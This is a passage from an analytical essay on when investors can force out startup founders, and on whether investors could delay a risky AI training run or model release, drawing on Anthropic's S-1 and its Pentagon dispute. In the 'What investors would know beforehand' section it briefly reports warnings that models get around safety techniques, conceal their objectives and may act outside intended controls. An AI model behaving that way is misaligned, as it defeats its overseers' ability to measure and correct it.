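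| OpenAI, 2023 | A nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman; investors had no votes | High | Little before the dismissal | United behind Altman | Microsoft's job offers and the staff's threat to leave | He returned after five days | Three directors left; Altman accepted an investigation |
| Stability AI, 2023–24 | Mostaque said he had a majority of the votes | High | Claims that he had exaggerated his credentials | Two main backers against him; others loyal | A letter, then no more money | He resigned after five months | No known payment; the company lost key researchers |
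| Nvidia, 2026 | Huang had under 4% of the votes | None | Severe | Most who spoke publicly wanted him to stay | Public appeals, with President Trump's support | He resigned, then returned after eleven days | Closer supervision |
| SpaceX, 2026 | Musk has more than 80% of the votes, and in effect only he can remove himself | Large, but buyers were plentiful | Criticism of its governance | Split; some pension funds objected | Refusal to buy shares | No change | None |
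| Anthropic, 2026 | Founders have 50.1% of most votes; a trust elects most directors | Large in future, with $131 billion on hand | None comparable | No known campaign | None | No change | None |

### The conditions for a successful revolt

Investors can remove a founder even when the company doesn't urgently need money, as they did at Uber, which had billions in the bank. At WeWork, the need for cash was decisive. But a founder whose company needs cash may find it elsewhere, as Mostaque did for a few months at Stability AI. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and so far investors have been glad to supply the money.

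Investors don't need a scandal to force out a founder, either. Matthew Salzberg, who founded the meal-kit company Blue Apron, took it public in June 2017 with ten-vote shares that carried 98% of the votes. By the end of the year its share price was 70% below the offer price, and Aran and Pollman link his resignation as chief executive that November to the company's decline. Mark Zuckerberg has stayed in charge of Meta through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than half in its share price. He has said that he would have lost the job "at several points" without voting control. But the company, then called Facebook, did withdraw a plan for non-voting shares that would have let him sell stock and keep control, after shareholders sued.

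The investors in a revolt can also be fairly divided, as they were at Uber and Stability AI.

A majority of the votes protects a founder well only at a healthy company. Neumann had a majority, and so, together, did the founders of Peloton, the exercise-bike company. John Foley, its chief executive, held nearly 40% of the votes, and two co-founders held another 18%. In January 2022 Blackwells Capital, an activist hedge fund, began a campaign against Foley. It could not outvote the founders, so it put pressure on him personally. Its presentation to shareholders quoted his remarks about being a poor manager, and he resigned within weeks of the campaign's start.

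Foley was also under pressure from Goldman Sachs, which had repeatedly asked him for more collateral on personal loans because the Peloton shares he had pledged, once worth over $300 million, had lost about 90% of their value. He denied that this was the main reason he left.

Musk and Zuckerberg each control a majority of the votes at a company that can earn its own cash or easily sell shares. None of the founders who gave way had both advantages at the time.

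Two conditions seem necessary for a founder to give way. First, staying must put at risk something the founder values and cannot protect by voting, such as the company's cash, its staff or the price of the founder's own stake. This is nearly true by definition, since a founder with nothing to lose has no reason to go, but it explains why a large fall in Meta's share price was not enough. Second, the founder must find no friendlier backer before having to decide. Kalanick's supporters organized too late, and Mostaque's new investors delayed his exit by only a few months.

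Scandal, a short deadline, personal debt and grief seem to have speeded things up. Each was present in some cases and absent in others.

It is harder to tell whether investors have to offer the founder a comfortable way out, because they nearly always offered one. Kalanick kept a board seat, and Neumann and Foley at first stayed on as chairmen. Salzberg and Ben Silbermann, who resigned as chief executive of Pinterest in 2022, became executive chairmen. Parker Conrad of Zenefits negotiated a severance payment and kept his stock, including shares that vested in the six months after he left.

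### How the pressure differed at Uber and WeWork

At Uber, five investors made a threat that would have hurt them too if they had carried it out. A 10% fall in the company's value would have cost the five firms about $1.9 billion in total, nearly three times what Kalanick would have lost, so he might reasonably have suspected a bluff. But the firms had many other investments, while nearly all his wealth was in Uber, and Benchmark showed that it was serious when it sued him seven weeks later.

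A threat of publicity gives an investor the most leverage before the publicity happens, so Coatue lost some leverage over Stability AI once the press had its letter to the company.

Thousands of possible buyers each decided separately whether WeWork's shares were worth the price, and they lost nothing by staying away. Nobody had to threaten Neumann or organize a group. He could not persuade the buyers one by one, and the pressure on him grew with time.

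This made WeWork's mechanism slower than Uber's but more thorough. Kalanick resigned within a day of receiving the letter but kept his extra votes for another seven months. Neumann resigned six weeks after WeWork published its S-1, and within eleven weeks of publication he had also lost the chair and control of his votes.

The two mechanisms also suit different companies. Investors can threaten a founder's reputation even if the company has plenty of money, but they need serious accusations. They can refuse to provide money without accusing anyone, but this works only if the company needs it.

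### Founders outside the headlines

Reporters cover a founder's fall when the company is famous, so the well-known cases are a biased sample. They can also go out of date quickly. *Jensen Huang joins list of high-profile founders ousted from their own companies* (Casiano, 2026) grouped Huang with Steve Jobs and Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang on the day Huang resigned, but he returned eleven days later.

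Studies show that founders of ordinary startups often lose the top job. Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, analyzed 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their company was three years old, and only 40% still were in the fourth year. Fewer than a quarter led their company's IPO. van Dijk (2018), in *The Transition from Founder to CEO*, a summary of Wasserman's work, reports that investors force out four in five founders. This probably means four in five of those who left. Up to a quarter of all founders stayed until the IPO, so if investors had forced out four in five of all founders, hardly any could have left by choice.

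*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) found a much lower rate in a much larger sample. About 15% of the 11,929 venture-backed companies it studied, all founded between 1995 and 2008, had replaced a founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

Much of the gap probably comes from which companies each study sampled. Most startups fail, and a founder who is still in charge when the company closes never counts as replaced. Wasserman's three-year figure covers only companies that had lasted three years, and Broughman and Fried's figure of 60% covers only companies that reached an IPO. So the replacement rate seems to rise with the success of the companies sampled, although the studies also define replacement differently.

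Wasserman calls this the "paradox of entrepreneurial success" in STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a recorded talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship program. Founders celebrate finishing the product or raising a new round of money, but he found in his data that both make them more likely to lose the job. A finished product calls for different skills, such as selling, and a new round usually brings in investors with more say.

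### When investors win the board

Most investors who want a new chief executive don't need an informal veto, because they control the board. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the directors of 7,780 startups from 2002 to 2017. They sorted the boards by whether founders or investors held most of the seats, and used the term "shared control" for boards where neither did and independent directors could break the tie.

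Control usually passed from founders to investors in stages. Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first round of funding. At the second round, control was shared on 36% of boards, and by the fourth, venture capitalists controlled 62%. When founders lost control from one year to the next, it became shared 71% of the time. Investors took over in 85% of the cases where shared control ended.

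Uber and WeWork were unusual because, even after many rounds of funding, their investors could not remove the founder in a board vote that would last. Startups like these have become more common. Among companies that first raised money in 2003, venture capitalists controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among companies that first raised money in 2013.

Ewens and Malenko connect the change to founders' bargaining power. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so many software startups no longer had to buy their own servers and needed less money at the start. In the industries that benefited most, investors became less likely to control the board than in other industries. Founders also controlled more boards in regions where venture firms had more unspent money.

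These two findings have opposite implications for AI developers. Their computing bills are enormous, which should give investors more control. But many investors are competing to fund them, which should give founders more control, and at SpaceX and Anthropic the founders have ended up in the stronger position.

Extra votes may protect a chief executive less than their critics fear. Aran and Pollman cite a 2008 study of newly public companies, in which 58% of those with two classes of shares changed their chief executive within five years, compared with 62% of those with a single class. The difference was not statistically significant. The study counted all departures, including voluntary ones, so it doesn't show how many controlling founders gave way under pressure. Aran and Pollman write that this number is difficult to establish, though they think such departures happen regularly.

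### Does removing a founder help?

In a simple comparison, companies that replace a founder do worse. Ewens and Marx suspected that this was because investors tend to step in when a company is already in trouble. They therefore studied changes in how 14 states enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. These changes made founders easier or harder to replace, regardless of how the company was doing. Where courts enforce the agreements strictly, experienced outsiders are harder to hire, and investors replace fewer founders.

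By this measure, replacing a founder made an IPO or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit seemed larger when the founder then left the company altogether. Uber and WeWork both kept the founder on the board at first. But non-compete rules affect all of a startup's hiring, so some of the benefit may have come from their effect on other hires.

*The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2015) also found that each extra level of founder control, meaning the chief executive's job or control of the board, was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. This is only a correlation. A startup that has raised a lot of money is usually worth more, and its founder has usually given up more control to raise that money.

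Danny Kim, a management professor at Wharton, is more skeptical about removals. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, he argues that founders are often the people with the authority and vision to change a company from within. Both views may be right about different companies. An average gives an investor little guidance on whether to remove a particular founder, which is a reason to hesitate.

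### Why investors wait

Legal scholars who have studied Uber and WeWork focus less on how investors removed the founders than on why they took so long. Pollman argues in *Startup Governance* (2019) that conflicts among founders, investors, executives and employees multiply as a startup grows, and that startup boards often fail to monitor the company. Uber fits this description, since its investors let Kalanick add three board seats in 2016 and moved against him only after months of public scandal.

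Langevoort and Sale (2021), in *Corporate Adolescence*, make a similar argument about WeWork, which went through eight rounds of private funding. They compare a startup that stays private for so long to a teenager who takes risks and breaks rules without enough supervision, until bad habits become part of its culture. They fault the directors for protecting the investors they represented when their duty was to the company as a whole, and note that less sophisticated investors bear much of the cost. WeWork's directors sued SoftBank in 2020 on behalf of smaller shareholders, but most of the damage had already been done.

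Investors have several reasons to stay quiet, including the fear of being seen as hostile to founders. A venture firm makes most of its money from a few very successful startups, and the founders of those startups can usually choose among several firms. Aran and Pollman describe investors and founders as repeat players who need each other for the next venture, so both sides try to make a forced departure look friendly. Broughman and Wansley, in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, go further and argue that venture capitalists are "increasingly abandoning their traditional role as monitors" and giving founders more equity and control.

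Investors also wait for one another to act. The one that leads a revolt bears the legal fees, uses its partners' time and loses goodwill, while every shareholder benefits. Suppose that a new chief executive would add $2 billion to a company's value, and that leading the campaign costs $50 million. An investor with 2% would gain $40 million, so it would lose money by leading but profit if another investor led. An investor with 13% would gain $260 million. But if the campaign had only a one-in-five chance of success, its expected gain would be $52 million, barely more than the cost.

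This helps explain why Benchmark led the revolt at Uber. It owned 13% of the company, while the other four firms that signed the letter owned 15% between them, or less than 4% each on average. In a public company, an activist fund can get around the problem by buying a large stake first. Elliott Management bought 9% of Pinterest in 2022, and one of its managers joined the board within months, although two of the co-founders held about 70% of the votes.

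A firm that invests late has a further reason to keep quiet, because it often wants to invest again in the next round and the founder has a large say in who can take part. Such firms include sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and large companies, which may never have planned to supervise a startup. Pollman (2025), in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, describes how this variety of investors and the ups and downs of the market keep changing how startups are run. A founder can easily replace a critical investor when money is plentiful, but has to listen when it is scarce.

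A late investor can also protect itself without fighting the founder. Aran and Pollman note that private companies sometimes avoid a visible fall in their valuation by giving new investors stronger contractual protections. An investor who is sure to get its money back before the founder is paid has less reason to care who runs the company.

### What the revolt cost Benchmark

Benchmark is a good test of whether investors are right to fear for their reputation, because it forced out a famous founder and then sued him. In the same month, Fortune's *Founder Friendly Startup Investing Is Over* (2017) predicted that investors would demand more control, but Axios had warned that founders might avoid the firms that signed the letter.

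Benchmark suffered little immediate damage. The three shareholders who asked it to leave Uber's board did not succeed. Benchmark sold about $900 million of stock in the SoftBank deal and was still the second-largest shareholder when Uber went public.

But Benchmark already owned that stake. Any harm to its reputation would have come later, when a founder with several offers chose another firm, and neither the founder nor Benchmark would have much reason to announce that. So Benchmark's success at Uber doesn't show that the revolt did the firm no harm.

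Evidence about other firms suggests that a well-regarded investor can withstand the consequences of forcing out a founder. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), which summarizes research by Conti and Graham, reports that investors who replace chief executives tend to have more experience and better reputations than others. Perhaps only such firms can withstand the consequences. Founders do seem to be more careful with investors who have replaced chief executives. Ewens and Malenko found that when a first round included a venture firm with a record of doing so, the board was 19% more likely to have an independent director with a tie-breaking vote. A firm with that reputation may therefore still get the deal but have to accept a neutral director. Their data can't include deals that such firms never got.

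Andreessen Horowitz, another leading venture firm, pushed for Conrad's resignation from Zenefits in 2016. That didn't deter Kalanick, whose own investors had forced him out of Uber, from later taking its money for his robotics company. But its pressure on Conrad was less public than Benchmark's lawsuit, and the firm may have suffered less for that reason.

Fortune's prediction was wrong, at least for companies that investors are eager to own, since dual-class IPOs have become more common. But Benchmark's example did not deter every firm from confronting a founder, as Coatue's letter to Mostaque shows.

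## Whether investors could stop a risky training run or model release

The investors who forced out Travis Kalanick at Uber and Adam Neumann at WeWork wanted a new chief executive and did not ask either company to cancel a product. To stop a dangerous AI model, investors would need a decision veto, the power to block a single act while the founder stays in charge. They could use it to block a model's release or a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model.

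In the earlier cases, investors rarely tried to block a specific decision, and they had mixed results when they did. SoftBank wanted WeWork to withdraw its IPO in September 2019, but the company went ahead until it found too few buyers. SoftBank also wanted Uber to retreat from Asia, and Uber partly did, though for its own reasons. Facebook dropped a plan to issue non-voting shares after shareholders sued. Shareholders who object to an AI model are unlikely to have grounds to sue before it causes harm.

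### The case for an investor veto

AI developers need so much outside money that they must keep persuading investors to provide more. *When good money goes bad* (McDonald, 2026) cites a reported projection that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026 and make no profit before 2030. By early March 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in the previous month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). If the largest investors in such a company refused to fund the next round unless it delayed a model, the founders would have to delay the model or find the money elsewhere.

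Shareholders also have a financial reason to fear an accident. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that perhaps the whole insurance industry could not (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders would then bear the uninsured losses, up to the full value of their shares. Customers could also leave, including the businesses that provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

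Investors have acted over less serious problems than a risky training run or model release. The five firms that wrote to Kalanick complained of a trade secrets suit, deceptive software and a damaged reputation. Shareholders in a public company can also sell within minutes, which hurts employees who hold its stock. That matters to an AI developer because it needs to keep most of its researchers.

Investors can therefore make a believable threat. But to stop a particular model, they would also have to learn about the danger in time and want to prevent it.

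### Timing

Kalanick resigned four months after a former engineer's blog post began Uber's run of scandals. Neumann stepped down six weeks after WeWork published its S-1, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI resigned five months after his investors' letter. A lab may release a model within days or weeks of finishing its tests, so investors who took as long to remove a founder might be too late to stop the release.

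Outside pressure sometimes works within days. Sam Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal, and Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia eleven days after he resigned. But everyone learned of their departures at once, and investors and many employees wanted the same thing, whereas companies usually keep a release secret until they announce it. Benchmark collected signatures against Kalanick in a weekend, but its partner sat on Uber's board and complaints had been accumulating since February.

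Refusing to provide money takes longer still, because it stops a later model rather than the current one. Suppose a lab raises money every nine months and starts a four-month training run one month after a round closes. It can finish the run and sell the model for four months before it needs investors again.

Investors' best chance to gain a veto over risky training runs would come before they invest, when they could ask for a contractual right to approve runs above a certain size. Preferred stock usually gives them a similar say over new debt. With this right, they could legally block a run without having to pressure the founder. But an investor who insisted on it could lose the deal to one who did not.

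Investor pressure after a release can still limit the harm in some cases. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, such as Stability's Stable Diffusion. A model can also be dangerous before its release. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that misaligned models in internal use could undermine its research or operate outside its intended controls.

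### What investors would know beforehand

Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and most investors have less access than a director. Even Benchmark, which had a seat on Uber's board, said it did not learn for about a year what Kalanick knew about the files taken from Google.

An IPO makes it harder to warn investors privately. US securities rules generally stop a public company from giving important news to selected shareholders before the rest of the market, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A shareholder who learned of a dangerous training run under such an agreement generally could not trade on the information, and so could not sell in protest.

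Some investors know more than others because they are also suppliers. Amazon provides cloud computing to Anthropic, which is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips (Albergotti 2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). A supplier can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and could refuse to provide more. But it can't tell from usage whether the resulting model is dangerous, and it earns money from every large run.

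Anthropic itself may not know when a training run or model is risky. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, so they help build their successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its S-1 that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred." Nolan reports a related warning that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result."

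Outside evaluators with access to the company would be more likely than shareholders to spot a problem. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, expects Anthropic to accept evaluators inside the company. If those evaluators published a warning before a release, investors would have a reason to act.

### Why investors may prefer speed

Venture firms often want founders to take more risk, according to the law professors Broughman and Wansley. They reason that a venture fund makes most of its gains from one or two companies that grow enormously, so it does best when all its founders aim for that kind of growth, even if most of them fail. Earlier scholars had described venture firms mainly as monitors who keep founders in line.

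For example, suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. If every founder plays it safe, each stake doubles and the fund ends up with $400 million. If every founder gambles, each has a one-in-ten chance of multiplying the fund's money by 50 and otherwise loses all of it. One success returns $500 million, and if the startups succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 88%. The fund should prefer the gamble, but each founder has only one company and would face a 90% chance of ending up with nothing.

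Broughman and Wansley argue that venture firms overcome founders' caution with an unwritten bargain. Founders pursue the risky strategy, and in return they get a chance to sell some shares early, job security when the company struggles and a soft landing if it fails. Preferred stock also encourages founders to take risks. Investors who hold it are paid first when a company sells for a modest price, so the founder gains much more from a huge success than from a modest one. Josh Kopelman of First Round Capital compared venture capital to jet fuel and said "some people don't want to build a jet." His firm was one of the five that had asked Kalanick to resign in 2017.

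People outside the bargain get nothing for the risk they bear. In a summary of their article *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, Broughman and Wansley write that venture firms "skip monitoring, indulge self-dealing, and push managers to take risks."

Shareholders' limited liability makes the problem worse when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion would gain $50 billion in value by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. The early release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage and bankrupts the lab.

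| | Expected gain from early release | Expected loss from an accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world together | $50 billion | $100 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| All the lab's shareholders | $50 billion | $10 billion | Gain $40 billion |
| An investor with 1% of the lab | $500 million | $100 million | Gains $400 million |
| An index fund with 1% of every listed company, if a fifth of the damage falls on the others | $500 million | $300 million | Gains $200 million |

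The index fund has more reason for caution than the venture firm because it also owns companies the accident would hurt. In this example, it would oppose the early release only if more than two-fifths of the damage fell on its other holdings. An index fund that owned several competing labs would also gain less when one overtook another, so it might prefer that they all slow down. But its managers have a duty to seek returns for their clients, and much of the harm from a catastrophe, such as deaths, would not appear in share prices.

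Broughman and Wansley's argument only partly fits AI labs. They wrote about startups such as Uber, WeWork and FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and assumed that founders are more cautious than investors because their wealth is tied up in one company. An AI founder may already be rich, or may care more about winning the AI race than about money. Investors would have a reason to hold back a founder who was more reckless than they were. Neumann's share sale failed partly because buyers disliked WeWork's losses.

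Public shareholders also have reasons to favor speed. McDonald, a business professor, draws on the late Harvard scholar Clayton Christensen, who warned young companies against investors who want growth quickly but will wait for profit. McDonald argues that a company that goes public at $1 trillion takes on such investors almost by definition, because its share price already assumes enormous growth. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit its revenue.

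According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told shareholders that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. He also reads its S-1 as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, because the company wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A shareholder who believed this would see a canceled training run as a threat to the investment, and so would have another reason not to want a pause.

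### Which labs still need investors' money

Anthropic needs new investors less than it did before its IPO. Buyers paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had said two days earlier that it was selling all but about 24 million of the shares, so it received about $92 billion before fees. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that makes roughly $220 billion, more than 15 times OpenAI's projected loss for 2026.

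An investor who objects to Anthropic's next model can sell their shares, but the sale takes no money from the company. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies may need to raise more money from investors to fund their spending plans, but neither needs their permission before its next release.

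OpenAI is more exposed to investor pressure, since it was still expecting large losses while preparing for its own IPO. Buyers have the most leverage in the weeks before a share sale, as WeWork found. If OpenAI caused a serious accident in those weeks, it might have to postpone a release to save the IPO. But investors would have reason to favor releasing a new model that seemed safe, because it would probably raise the share price.

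Investors have the most power over labs that struggle to raise money, such as Stability AI in 2023. Those labs are less likely to build the most capable models, which cost the most to train. Threatening to withhold money would therefore work least well at the labs most likely to build a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest public example of investors reacting to an AI company's safety policy involves a dispute about how customers may use a model, not whether to release it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. The Pentagon's chief technology officer during the dispute was Emil Michael, the Kalanick confidant whom Uber's directors had pushed out in June 2017.

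In late February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk," which he said would bar every government contractor from using its technology. Anthropic's backers had a lot to lose because they had just invested $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026).

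Most of what is known about their response comes from a few days of reporting in early March, much of it based on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) has the most detail.

| What investors did | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted a solution | For a settlement | Seven unnamed people (Reuters) |
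| The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about solutions | For a settlement | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Asked contacts in the Trump administration to calm the dispute | For a settlement | Two unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth | Neutral | Two unnamed people (Albergotti) |
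| A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote that it was "concerned" about the threatened label, without naming Anthropic | For Anthropic | Letter dated March 4 (Reuters) |
| J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds and Jacques Tohme of Amerocap criticized Anthropic's approach | Against Anthropic | Interviews on the record (Mathews) |
| Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital and Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital supported its stand | For Anthropic | On the record (Mathews) |

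The four named investors were divided. Russell respected Anthropic's positions on surveillance and weapons but was disappointed that the company had discussed national security matters in public. He also thought US adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Hable said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Anthropic has roughly 270 investors. The opinions of the largest matter more, and none of the four was among them.

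Amazon's position is less clear, because its trade group defended Anthropic while its chief executive reportedly would not. Albergotti found that other large backers had stayed silent in public, but that doesn't show they disagreed with Anthropic. One investor told him that speaking up might anger the administration further, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

Some investors were frustrated with Amodei. One person briefed on the discussions told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem." But some investors also thought that giving in to the government would alienate employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. OpenAI's staff had helped its investors bring back Altman in 2023, but Anthropic's investors expected staff to resist what some investors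 wanted.

None of these reports mentions a threat to withhold money or remove Amodei. The investors who pressed Anthropic asked for a settlement, which might not have meant giving up the restrictions. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon at the same time, and Altman said the deal prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Still, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic, and none of the investors, in these accounts, asked for an additional safeguard.

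Anthropic kept its restrictions and challenged the label in court. A federal district court largely sided with it in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors kept funding the company despite the dispute. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times its February valuation.

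Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence about investors' power, because they had little reason to use it. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, and the company's projected annual revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion within weeks. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the same investors might have pushed much harder if business customers had left in large numbers.

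The Council of Institutional Investors did not ask SpaceX to change its AI models either when it objected to the company's governance in June.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people "within our organization" share this concern, according to Nolan. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Investors still bought $93.5 billion of shares. Some may not have believed the warnings, and others may have thought the risk would be the same whether or not they bought.

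Anthropic said less about how much profit it would give up to avoid these risks. It wrote that failing to manage certain risks from using its models to build new ones might hurt its "ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models." An investor could take this as a warning that safety problems may delay products. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a commercial reason to play these down, although securities law also punishes it for hiding serious risks.

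Anthropic is free to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasted this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Gadinis said the rules for public benefit corporations are meant to avoid that situation.

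The directors could also use the same freedom to choose profit. Ortutay cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described harms to other people mainly as possible costs to itself. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," covering the harms Anthropic's products could cause everyone else. This would help investors who already care about those harms. It would give other investors a reason to act only if the harms could also lead to lawsuits or new laws. Anthropic has warned that its own statements on AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," which gives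 it a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

### Who could stop a release

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, comes closer than any investor to having a veto over these decisions. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can override the company on safety, including by delaying or stopping a release, but he cites experts who spoke to The Verge and doubted that it would. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said the trust and the founders together hold the real power, so outsiders can only choose whether to trust them to balance society's interests.

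Investors could still help by protecting the people who have the authority to pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges them to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Shareholders could publicly ask the company about this at any time, without knowing about a particular model. But they would have to want the authority to survive, and many of them would most want the next product released after a missed target.

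A government can act against a model directly. In June 2026, after a US government order affecting Anthropic's models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. He thought this would have a "chilling effect" on research. The risk of such an order also makes a release worth less to investors.
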